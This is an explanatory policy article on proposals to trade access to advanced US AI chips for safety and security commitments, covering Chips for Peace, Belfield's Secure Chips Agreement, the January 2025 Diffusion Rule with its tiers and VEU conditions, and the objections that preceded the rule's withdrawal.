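# Access to US AI chips in exchange for safety and security commitments

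## Why chips give leverage, and the 2024 proposals to trade access for safety rules

One idea in export policy is to sell AI chips only to buyers who accept certain rules. The United States and a few allies could do this because they control the supply of the chips used to train the most capable AI models. The rules might cover how a buyer tests and releases its models, or only how it guards its hardware. Two papers from 2024 described the idea at length, and the Diffusion Rule of January 2025 brought a version of it into US regulation.

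An advanced AI chip is a data-centre processor powerful enough to fall under US export controls, such as Nvidia's H100 and its successors. Developers wire thousands of them together to train a large model, and need more to run the model for customers. Very few firms can supply them. Nvidia, an American company, dominates their design. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates about 90 per cent of them, and its only major competitors are Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. Fabrication requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands builds. O'Keefe (2024) wrote in *Chips for Peace* that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the supply chain's total value. Data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, are information that anyone can copy. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) argued that hardware therefore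 gives governments leverage over AI development that data and algorithms do not.

The instrument is the export licence: government permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer or country, which can carry conditions. In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses it. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), for which Compute Law Blog gives the formula:

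TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip performs per second, in trillions. Each counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is why the formula multiplies by two. An H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. Its score on 8-bit numbers is the same, because it works twice as fast but the bit length is half as large.

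The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed licence requirements on advanced chips bound for China in October 2022. A year later it extended them to more countries, with a presumption of denial for China and other arms-embargoed countries and a presumption of approval for most of the rest. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) cites China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and high-tech surveillance as the reasons for the controls. BIS loosened the controls in January 2026, when it began reviewing some sales to China case by case, but tightened them with a rule in November 2026. That rule covers data centres abroad that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

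### The bargain and its limit

A buyer accepts conditions only if access, even with the burden of complying, is worth more to it than its best alternative. That alternative may be a Chinese chip, a smuggled one, computing power rented in a country with laxer rules, or a model that someone else has trained and released. A government that wants a frontier data centre and has only one possible supplier will accept much stricter conditions than a ministry that can do its work with a downloaded model on older chips.

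The seller's conditions matter as much as its leverage. A safety condition governs how a company tests, trains or releases AI models, to prevent the models themselves from causing harm. For example, it might require a company to check whether a model can help with bioweapons before releasing it. A security condition protects chips or model weights from theft, smuggling or use by barred parties. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them has the model. A data centre could meet every existing security condition and still produce a dangerous model.

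Safety and security conditions are easy to confuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers sales of H200-class chips to China, calls for independent third-party testing, but the laboratory tests the chip's speed and memory, not any AI model. The other terms concern the screening of remote users and the supply of chips to American customers. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* likewise proposes lighter restrictions for chips that resist misuse and smuggling, which is also a security condition. Both are less ambitious than the 2024 proposals to trade chip access for safety rules.

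### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI and a former OpenAI employee, published "Chips for Peace" in July 2024. The title adapts "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's December 1953 address to the United Nations, which led to a similar bargain of help with civilian nuclear technology in return for oversight and limits on weapons. In an interview that month (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja 2024, *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"*), O'Keefe described the piece as an attempt to combine ideas that had been circulating for a while.

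O'Keefe thought the models of mid-2024 were of little use to anyone planning a biological attack, and that general-purpose AI agents were still hypothetical. He thought later systems might give attackers real help or escape their operators' control, and that governments should have a policy ready in case evidence of these dangers emerged.

Under the framework, states would make three commitments: safety regulation at home, benefit-sharing, and nonproliferation.

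Safety regulation would require each member to hold frontier AI systems developed or deployed on its territory to common standards, focused narrowly on preventing global catastrophe. O'Keefe left the content of the standards open, since nobody knew how to solve every safety problem, but he sketched a procedure for applying them. Each model would be evaluated for specific dangerous capabilities before deployment, and one without them would be left to national law. If a model had them, clear rules would determine whether the developer could deploy it and with what safeguards. Governments would find the relevant developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing.

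Benefit-sharing would require the countries that stand to gain most from AI to pay for spreading those gains, especially to members in the Global South. O'Keefe listed subsidised use of frontier models, help tailoring them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, training for local staff, and cash. He wanted the recipients to say which of these would make the deal attractive.

Nonproliferation would keep high-risk systems away from non-members. Its tools would be cybersecurity for model weights, export controls on chips and perhaps on cloud computing, and, more speculatively, mechanisms inside the chip that block certain uses. O'Keefe expected this part to initially resemble COCOM, the committee through which Western governments coordinated export controls during the Cold War.

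The commitments support one another. Safety rules cost members money and slow them down, and benefit-sharing compensates them for this. Nonproliferation makes staying outside less attractive, because export controls stop a country from keeping its rules lax and drawing developers away. O'Keefe saw a weakness in this arrangement: a member could take its share of chips and model weights, leave, and keep them. He asked for benefits that would empower the recipient but that it would lose if it defected, though he could not say what they would be. Access to a model hosted abroad comes closest, since the host can end it, but it also leaves the recipient dependent on the host.

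O'Keefe proposed that states negotiate standards, that a central intergovernmental organisation issue them, and that each member write them into its own law. He did not think states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, works in roughly this way. Experts from the organisation would inspect or evaluate members, members would assess one another, and the most powerful states would use intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy to find and correct lapses. A member that still failed to comply would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier AI hardware and software. Chips already delivered would keep working, so the chip-producing members would have to refuse licences for new chips and shut the expelled state out of their cloud services.

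### The Secure Chips Agreement

How much that penalty would hurt depends on how fast old chips lose their value. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that new generations arrive so quickly that a stockpile is out of date within years or even months, and a developer without fresh supply soon cannot compete at the frontier. Haydn Belfield, a University of Cambridge researcher who co-authored the report with Sastry and Heim, wrote the paper in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025. One of the four institutions he proposes in it is a "Secure Chips Agreement".

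Belfield modelled his proposal on Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). That article bars parties from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states outside the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Belfield proposed an International AI Agency to set standards for frontier AI, monitor compliance and promote access to the technology. Parties to the Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not comply with the agency's safeguards. A state that started complying could buy them again. Belfield considers this an improvement on the existing controls, which offered China no such path when he wrote.

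He lays out four phases:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records each transfer from factory to destruction. Reports from six companies would be enough to start it: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. A chain of custody makes the latest recorded holder answerable for a chip that goes astray, and auditors make random physical checks. They need not look at every chip, because a data centre fit for frontier training needs so many that sampling would probably turn up diversion.
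3. Manufacturers build controls into the chip. A chip might have to answer a coded signal within a set time, so that a late reply betrays a location further away than the owner has declared. Other features would limit how many chips a user can link together, or degrade a chip's performance unless it keeps receiving a signed approval.
4. The parties withhold chips from states that take no part in the International AI Agency.

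Only the last phase contains a safety condition. The earlier phases protect chips and model weights, which serves the existing goal of keeping them from China. Belfield presents this order as a strength because governments will probably tighten export controls anyway, which would preserve the option of using the controls for safety later. But a government could stop after the first three phases if they gave it all the protection it wanted against smuggling.

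Belfield's version for single firms has much more safety content. A developer would have to accept oversight before it could accumulate the chips for a frontier training run. Belfield ties the oversight to computing power because regulators often learn what a model can do only after someone has trained it. The threshold then in use was 10<sup>26</sup> operations for the whole training run, about five times his figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A developer planning a run above that threshold would notify the government and, eventually, submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, perhaps for approval in advance. It would also have to protect its model weights to a set standard. Data-centre operators would supply anonymised usage reports. Independent bodies would test the model during and after training, and a regulator could delay its release until the results were good enough.

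Those are safety conditions in the full sense, and Belfield developed them from duties that already existed in 2024, several of them in President Biden's executive order on AI. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a sympathetic comment on O'Keefe's essay by a Harvard law student, notes that the United States has since withdrawn the order and has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Washington would therefore have been asking importers to adopt rules it no longer had itself.

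### Where the nuclear comparison strains

O'Keefe conceded in the interview with Frazier and colleagues that uranium has two uses, while people put chips of various kinds into phones and game consoles. Belfield replies that the restrictions would cover only the most advanced AI chips, fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made. That answers the concern about phones, but it is a weaker answer for a hospital system or a weather service that wants a large cluster for harmless work. The uranium comparison doesn't help here, because reactor fuel differs physically from bomb material in its degree of enrichment, and nothing comparable separates one use of a chip from another. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, which Hatz co-wrote, makes this a main objection to proposals like O'Keefe's, because without a "weapons-grade" line it is hard to say what the buyer is giving up. The series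 recommends a bargain over capabilities, in which developers carry on unless an evaluation finds a dangerous ability agreed on beforehand. O'Keefe's own procedure starts from much the same evaluation, so here they disagree more about hardware restrictions than about where to draw the line.

In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue that an export cartel works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. They say chips fail this test because smugglers have carried Nvidia's best products into China on a large scale, the allied lead is temporary, and better algorithms get more out of weaker hardware. They add that even one old nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas AI gains value by degrees, so second-best models will be good enough for most business, criminal and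 military purposes. This is a strong argument against trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading at all, but a weaker one against setting terms for the handful of companies that train the largest models, because second-best hardware is a real handicap for them. Kahn and Horowitz also accept that export controls can gain some time.

Verification is the hardest of the acknowledged problems. O'Keefe wrote that nobody knew whether monitoring and enforcement could work at a cost states and citizens would accept, or whether controls inside chips would hold against a well-funded adversary. Nuclear inspection also developed slowly. The IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. Belfield points to a method in which an auditor sends coded challenges to random chips. The auditor learns from the replies whether a chip is busy, but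 nothing about what it is computing. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) thought that updates to a chip's built-in software could soon tie its operation to the terms of an export licence.

All of these methods check hardware. They can show where a chip is, whether it is running and perhaps how many others it is linked to, but not whether the model trained on it is safe, which Hatz's series calls very difficult to establish at present. A seller that insists on conditions it can check will therefore end up favouring security conditions, whatever its original aim. The idea of combining safety and security conditions has persisted since the 2024 papers, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a "safety-conditioned export framework" in which manufacturers gain markets by building verification into their chips.

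Even good instruments would not solve the problem of governments that do not want to find violations. O'Keefe's scheme relies on governments to regulate their own companies in good faith, but he acknowledged that they may go easy on national champions for security reasons, or build frontier systems themselves and regulate those even less. Expulsion is a poor remedy because the threat would deter chip importers far more than the United States, where the leading developers are. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in principle withhold lithography machines and fabrication, and Belfield imagines allies using such leverage to gain entry to a joint AI project. But neither O'Keefe nor Belfield explains who would penalize the US government for being lenient with an American company.

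Recipient countries may see the arrangement as a cartel of the rich. Belfield accepts that his agreement is open to a criticism long made of the NPT, that it divides the world into states that are allowed to hold a dangerous capability and states that are not. He names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as buyers likely to resent it. Asked about "neocolonialism" in the interview, O'Keefe answered that AI catastrophes would harm countries that had no part in causing them, so doing nothing is also unjust, and that generous benefit-sharing keeps the restrictions fair. The nuclear record gives this answer only modest support. O'Keefe reports that some in the Global South think programmes like the IAEA's have fallen short of their aspirations, and Atoms for Peace sped up the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases, according to Hatz's series.

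Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works and reports a contrast that Boudreaux and colleagues draw between a nuclear proposal that failed and one that succeeded. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1940s American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. The 2024 chip proposals are more like the Baruch Plan than the NPT because the side with the lead writes the rules.

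A Chinese chip industry would also erode that lead. O'Keefe noted in July 2024 that China had surprised many observers by making seven-nanometre chips, at some scale, on older lithography machines. Belfield thought that an independent Chinese supply was years if not decades away and that smuggling was small, a judgement that fits badly with the reports Kahn and Horowitz cite. He also stated his assumption that progress would keep requiring more and more computing power, with training runs perhaps 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030. He wrote that if better algorithms or training spread over many sites broke that pattern, his scenarios would be much less motivating. Either development makes the buyer's best alternative more valuable and leaves the seller less room to set conditions.

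The JOLT Digest comment concludes that the club should admit countries able to become technologically independent, even if they are not like-minded, because excluded countries might form a rival coalition. O'Keefe made a similar but more limited point, writing that a successful Chinese industry would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless the members let China in. Belfield thought an agency of US allies without China was more likely, partly because Beijing objected to the same chip controls that would draw other countries in.

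## The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and what it asked of chip buyers

O'Keefe and Belfield both wanted conditions that would bind a chip buyer long after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had a programme that worked this way. In June 2007 it created validated end user (VEU) status, which let buyers it had vetted in advance receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. According to BIS's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), the aim was to sell more to civilian companies in China without helping the Chinese military. Applicants had to show a record of purely civil work, and an interagency committee considered each request. BIS added India to the programme that October.

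In October 2024 BIS opened the programme to data centres, except those in China and the other arms-embargoed countries. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) required each applicant to list its current and likely customers, submit its cybersecurity and staffing plans, and state how much computing power each use would need. The applicant also had to admit American inspectors and report twice a year on its chips and customers. Its government was also expected to give Washington assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology. BIS's sample conditions all concerned security: guards, access controls, inspections, and keeping large amounts of computing power from countries of concern.

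### A licence for every country

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) built the Diffusion Rule on this programme. It issued the rule, titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, but the Trump administration withdrew it just before that date.

The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. Earlier controls had applied to particular groups of countries, and BIS pointed to reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in places the controls did not cover. A worldwide requirement would let BIS see where large numbers of chips were going. BIS softened the requirement by varying amounts for three groups of countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) likened these groups to first class, coach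 and no ticket.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. BIS chose places whose governments had acted against diversion and whose companies would, in its view, use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Companies there could buy chips without a licence, but each buyer had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to anyone outside Tier 1 without permission, and not to rent such outsiders enough computing power to train the largest models. A White House fact sheet's description of this as "no restrictions" was therefore not quite right. The licence exception also depended on the nationality of the parent company, so the German subsidiary of an Indian firm could not use it.

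Tier 3 was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China. Little changed for them, and BIS still presumed it would refuse licences.

All other countries were in Tier 2. The law firm Gibson Dunn's analysis, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), notes that Tier 2 grouped Israel, Singapore and several members of NATO and the European Union with countries that Washington regards as serious smuggling risks. The firm thought their common feature was that Washington believed none had yet adopted controls on AI chips like those of Tier 1 countries.

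### Four ways to buy in Tier 2

BIS stated its limits in TPP, so dividing by an H100's score of about 15,800 gives the number of chips.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Any buyer outside Tier 3 without a Tier 3 parent | 26.9 million TPP a year | About 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | Buyers without VEU status | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 | About 50,000 |
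| National VEU | An approved company, in one country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal VEU | An approved Tier 1 company, in many countries | Shares of the company's own computing power | Depends on the company |

The small-order exception was for universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses, and the White House expected it to cover the great majority of orders. BIS treated a corporate group as one buyer, so a company could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer rather than through a distributor. Chips sold under the exception did not count against the country's cap. Since the limit was in total processing performance (TPP), a buyer of newer chips with twice the H100's TPP could get only half as many chips as a buyer of H100s.

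Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the licensed chips in a country reached 790 million TPP, and would then refuse further applications. The cap covered the whole three years, although chips that broke down or left the country no longer counted. Each application had to include a purchase order or similar contract for the actual quantity.

A company that wanted more could apply to become a national VEU. By 2027 each national VEU could hold about 320,000 H100s in one country, more than six times the cap for all unvetted buyers there. A country could have several national VEUs, each with its own allowance, and none of their chips counted against the cap. The cap therefore limited only buyers that had not accepted the VEU conditions, and BIS wrote that it wanted the cap to encourage them to qualify. Gibson Dunn similarly interpreted the whole rule as using control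 of computing power to pressure AI developers into joining a system that the United States and its allies could monitor.

BIS estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would need in each period. It set even a national VEU's allowance about 12 months, or one generation, behind that estimate.

The universal VEU was for Tier 1 companies that build in many countries, chiefly the large American cloud providers. Each could buy chips without a fixed limit, but could place no more than 25 per cent of its computing power outside Tier 1 countries and no more than 7 per cent in any single Tier 2 country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

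An American universal VEU that owned the equivalent of one million H100s, or 15.8 billion TPP, would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could place at most 250,000 outside Tier 1, with no more than 70,000 in any one Tier 2 country, so it would need at least four such countries to use its full allowance. The remaining 250,000 could go to Tier 1 partners such as Japan or Norway. To add 70 chips in a country where it had reached the limit, the company would have to add 930 elsewhere. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in the export regulations for a requirement about where a company keeps its computing power.

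Seventy thousand chips is also more than the 50,000 that a country's unvetted buyers could license in total. A Tier 2 government could therefore get a large data centre fairly easily if an American company owned it. For a locally owned one, it needed both an arrangement with Washington and a domestic company that could become a national VEU.

### Control of model weights

Limits on chips would achieve little if a company could train a model in the United States and send the weights abroad. The rule therefore created the first US export control on model weights. It covered closed models (those whose weights the developer has not published) trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) put that threshold at about twice the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the control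 affected no existing model.

BIS would presumptively refuse any licence to send such weights to a company from outside Tier 1. A company from Tier 1 could store them in Tier 1 or Tier 2 without a licence, but in Tier 2 its facility had to meet the main security conditions for VEUs. Customers elsewhere could still use the model over the internet. BIS said it was strict because weights are easy to copy, and a terrorist group that obtained them once might have the model's full abilities permanently.

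The control also applied to weights that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US rules, which at the time meant nearly all advanced chips. Gibson Dunn doubted that all foreign developers would learn of this claim of US jurisdiction, or accept it if they did.

BIS exempted models with published weights because it knew of none trained above the threshold and judged that, for the time being, their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one, since nobody would need to steal it. The threshold would therefore rise as open models improved. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested AI models, and the Department of Energy were to determine which published model was the most powerful.

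### The conditions for VEUs

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the conditions for validated end users (VEUs) in 19 paragraphs in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations. The conditions applied to both kinds of VEU, except for the notification rule and the ratios for universal VEUs.

To qualify, a company had to have no ties, including joint research, to the military and intelligence bodies that the export rules bar. It had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or network equipment from Chinese or other Tier 3 companies. BIS also required it to report most Tier 3 investors and to follow American rules on investment in China, even if it was not an American company. A Gulf cloud provider with Huawei equipment in its network would have had to replace that equipment and give up some Chinese business before it could qualify.

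The data centre needed the security controls of FedRAMP High, the strictest level at which the US government approves cloud services for its own agencies. These controls come from NIST 800-53, a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and BIS added nine more from it. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. The server core could not have windows, and the data centre needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The company also needed a plan to prevent others, presumably including the host government, from seizing its chips.

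For the weights of models above the threshold, the operator had to use dedicated machines that held no other organisation's data. It also had to limit how fast information could leave through each connection that gave access to the weights, directly or indirectly. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the connection had to be a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one that only answers users' queries. For a model whose weights fill one terabyte, that rate is about 63 kilobytes per second:

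10<sup>12</sup> bytes ÷ (182.5 days × 86,400 seconds per day) ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

A busy chatbot service could easily send out more than that, so in practice the limit would have forced operators to offer outsiders only a query service.

The operator had to vet everyone who could enter the data centre unescorted. It had to exclude anyone who had worked for a Tier 3 government, military or intelligence service, and look more closely at anyone who had worked for a Tier 3 company. It also needed a programme to detect insider threats.

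Other paragraphs dealt with tracking the chips, much like the registry and chain of custody in Belfield's proposal. The company had to secure shipments, report any theft within 30 days, and give BIS a count of its chips at each facility every February and August. An applicant for national VEU status also had to explain how it could prove that its chips were still in the authorised country. BIS suggested measuring how quickly the chips responded to nearby secure servers, a simple form of the location check that Belfield wanted to build into chips.

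The company also had to ensure that nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses. It had to keep records for five years and cooperate with BIS audits. A company that broke the conditions could lose its VEU status in one country or everywhere, and BIS could deny it further chips, though chips already installed would keep working.

A company could apply for VEU status immediately, but the requirements on data-centre security, protection of weights and staff vetting were not binding until 15 January 2026. For most of the first year, it could have received chips by promising to meet the most demanding conditions later.

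### What governments had to give

BIS treated the role of governments inconsistently. Under one part of the rule, the US government "may" seek assurances from the host government before granting national VEU status, but Supplement No. 10 makes an arrangement between the two governments a condition of that status. If either government ended the arrangement, national VEUs in that country could lose their status, and universal VEUs could lose the right to operate there. A company that fully complied with the rule could therefore lose its supply of chips because of a diplomatic dispute.

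The prospect of a higher cap gave governments a second reason to negotiate. BIS could as much as double a country's cap, to 1.58 billion TPP or about 100,000 H100s, if its government gave suitable assurances. The rule describes these as a commitment to protect advanced chips in line with US national security interests. The White House described the arrangements more broadly, as aligning a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. It also spoke of "shared values" in how countries develop and use AI, but neither document included a duty to test models or regulate their developers. When BIS published the rule, its list of countries with a raised cap was empty.

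The Diffusion Rule asked much less of governments than Chips for Peace would have, since Chips for Peace called for domestic safety regulation. Under the rule, a country with no AI safety law could have had its chip cap doubled for protecting chips well.

### Safety and security in the rule

Nearly all the conditions in Supplement No. 10 are security conditions. The human rights paragraph doesn't fit well under either security or safety. It limits what people do with the chips but sets no requirements for how a company tests, trains or releases a model.

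Paragraph 7 came closest to a safety condition. It barred a VEU from training a closed model above the threshold outside Tier 1, or for a company from outside Tier 1, unless BIS agreed. This governed where and for whom a model was trained, but not how. A company that could not train a model in Malaysia could train it in Texas with the same data and the same precautions, if any. Any safety rules would have to come from the law of the Tier 1 country. The supplement did not require testing a model for dangerous capabilities before or after training, which is the first step in O'Keefe's procedure. The AI Safety Institute's only task under the rule was to compare how powerful models were, so that BIS knew which weights to control.

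The Bureau of Industry and Security gave much broader reasons for the rule. It cited intelligence assessments that AI could help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance. It wrote of "safety mitigations" and promised large quantities of chips to buyers that met "robust security and safety standards". It also quoted a presidential memorandum warning that AI could cause harm "even without malicious intent" if it lacked sufficient protections. None of the VEU conditions covers accidental harm caused by a model that is still in its rightful owner's possession.

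BIS argued that security would also serve safety. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as for help with weapons, and anyone who has the weights can remove these safeguards more easily. Preventing theft of the weights therefore helps keep the safeguards in place. BIS also expected that slowing the spread of the largest clusters would give governments time to understand each generation of models and develop protections. Both arguments have some merit when the concern is theft by a hostile state or a terrorist group. But the first assumes that the developer has built good safeguards, which the rule did not require, and the second assumes that someone would use the extra time to develop protections.

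BIS attached conditions on investment, hiring and human rights, which go far beyond the physical protection of a chip, so the nature of export controls does not explain the absence of testing. A more likely explanation is that security standards already had accredited assessors, while tests for dangerous capabilities had no comparable system. BIS could have added such tests for national VEUs, because it could impose further requirements depending on the risks of a location. It ruled this out for universal VEUs, which included the companies most likely to train frontier models, by promising to require nothing beyond the supplement when it granted the status.

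The rule was far from a control on dangerous models as such, because the supplement ends by stating that nothing in it prevents the intentional publication of weights. A developer would need a licence, which BIS would presumably refuse, to send a closed model to a single company in Brazil, but could lawfully post the same weights online for everyone. If that model was the most powerful yet published, every weaker closed model would also become exempt from the control.

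## Objections to the Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal in May 2025

BIS took comments on the Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025, the day companies had to start complying. Chipmakers, cloud companies and several allied governments objected long before then. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted BIS to keep and tighten the rule, and several research institutes supported at least its main aims.

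### The case for the rule

Supporters cared first about where companies would build the largest clusters. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), US officials reasoned that if AI became the central strategic technology, the United States and its closest allies should have physical control of the most capable systems. Cheap power and foreign subsidies, however, drew data centres abroad. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) compared data centres to solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, which originated in the United States but which Chinese companies now dominate. Anthropic thought that without strong controls the country could depend on foreign data centres within three to five years. The limits on where cloud companies could put their chips would have disrupted little at first, since more than half of AI data-centre capacity was already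 in the United States and over three-quarters in Tier 1, according to estimates cited by Harithas.

A worldwide licence would also make smuggling harder. BIS extended its controls to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly because of diversion, and smugglers then turned to Southeast Asia. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) predicts that they would move again if Washington controlled only the latest hotspots. Anthropic cited a Singapore case in which prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to pass servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* concludes that the Diffusion Rule and a companion rule on chip factories closed most of the loopholes that Chinese buyers had used. CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025)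 warns that even a short pause in the controls could set off a rush of stockpiling and smuggling.

Finally, the rule gave governments a reason to align their export controls with American ones. Anthropic wanted to turn this incentive into a requirement. A country with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement before it could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. The agreement would require it to match US export controls, act against smuggling and remote use by China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

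Harithas described how the rule would also tie private companies to American suppliers. An operator in Malaysia that had borrowed billions to build a data centre could not leave it empty while waiting for VEU approval, so it would probably lease the building to an American cloud company that already had approval. Once customers had moved their data there and trained their staff, switching to a Chinese provider would be expensive. In the RAND paper *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025) asked whether export controls could create a US-led AI ecosystem in this way.

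Companies on both sides of the debate had money at stake. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models, stand to gain if controls hold back cheap open models from China. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia earned more from chips sold abroad than at home. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and Harithas thought this would probably exceed the 7 per cent limit for a single Tier 2 country.

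### Would buyers turn to China?

The most common objection was that the caps would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn more than 99 per cent of the US chip industry's revenue, argued that buyers would choose less advanced and less secure systems if American ones were subject to quotas. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Oracle's Ken Glueck (2025) claimed that the rule would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80 per cent and hand it to China. Other critics cited drones as a precedent. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that Chinese drones arguably flooded the world after Washington restricted exports of American ones.

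In early 2025 China had few AI chips to sell. Harithas cites a projection that Huawei would have 1.8 million of its Ascend 910B and 910C chips made by the end of the year, while American companies would install 14.3 million AI chips in the United States alone. Nvidia's newest chip was six to eight times as fast as the 910B. Harithas expected China to supply its own companies first. Rhodium Group found that Huawei was building data centres abroad, particularly in the Middle East and North Africa, but that none yet had the hardware for AI.

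Glueck replied in a second post that a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them (Glueck (2025), in *America Last*). That is true, but doing so takes more electricity. By Anthropic's figures, even the newer Ascend 910C did only half as much computation per watt as Nvidia's GB200.

It was less clear how fast Chinese output would grow. Anthropic cited an estimate that only 20 per cent of Huawei's 910B chips were free of defects, with no improvement since 2020. Rhodium Group cited a press report that the yield on Huawei's AI chips had doubled to 40 per cent in a year. TSMC had also reportedly made Huawei enough chip dies for a million 910Cs despite sanctions, according to IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*.

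These figures make a mass switch to Chinese chips in 2025 implausible, but the caps were to run until the end of 2027, and Harithas warned that state funding might narrow the gap later. By 2026, CNAS described chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing. In a shortage, Nvidia loses few sales to a cap, because other customers will buy the chips. A shortage also gives the buyers who wait longest for American chips more reason to consider Huawei, though it does not show how many chips China can export.

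A buyer could also turn to a Chinese model without buying a Chinese chip. A week after BIS issued the rule, DeepSeek released R1, a model with published weights that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Harithas thought the caps would push Tier 2 countries towards efficient open models, many of them Chinese. The rule's defenders had a weaker answer to this objection, because BIS had exempted published weights and a ministry could run such a model on a modest number of chips.

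### Allies in the second tier

The European Commission protested on the day BIS issued the rule. Its *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists 17 of the 27 member states as affected, including Poland, Austria, Greece and the three Baltic countries.

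The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* objected to "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and to harm to the three countries' AI industries. The single market is meant to let companies operate across the EU on equal terms. Under the rule, a Polish-owned data centre in Germany could not have used the licence exception open to a German-owned one.

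Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in Tier 2, though the Semiconductor Industry Association put the number at more than twenty. Harithas expected Poland and the Baltic states to bitterly resent their placement after supporting US security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Glueck pointed out that Poland and Switzerland were in Tier 1 in a leaked draft but disappeared from the list within two weeks, and that the final version put Israel in the same group as Yemen.

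Defenders of the rule said that BIS had sorted countries by the risk of diversion. This makes sense for Malaysia but much less for Portugal. Analysts expected Malaysia's data-centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was due to lease 628 megawatts. The Carnegie Endowment's May article approved of the rule's basic structure but called the treatment of Poland, Portugal, Israel and Switzerland a mistake, because they posed little risk of smuggling. It favoured putting the whole EU in Tier 1. It also criticised BIS for offering Tier 2 countries a higher cap but no stated way into Tier 1.

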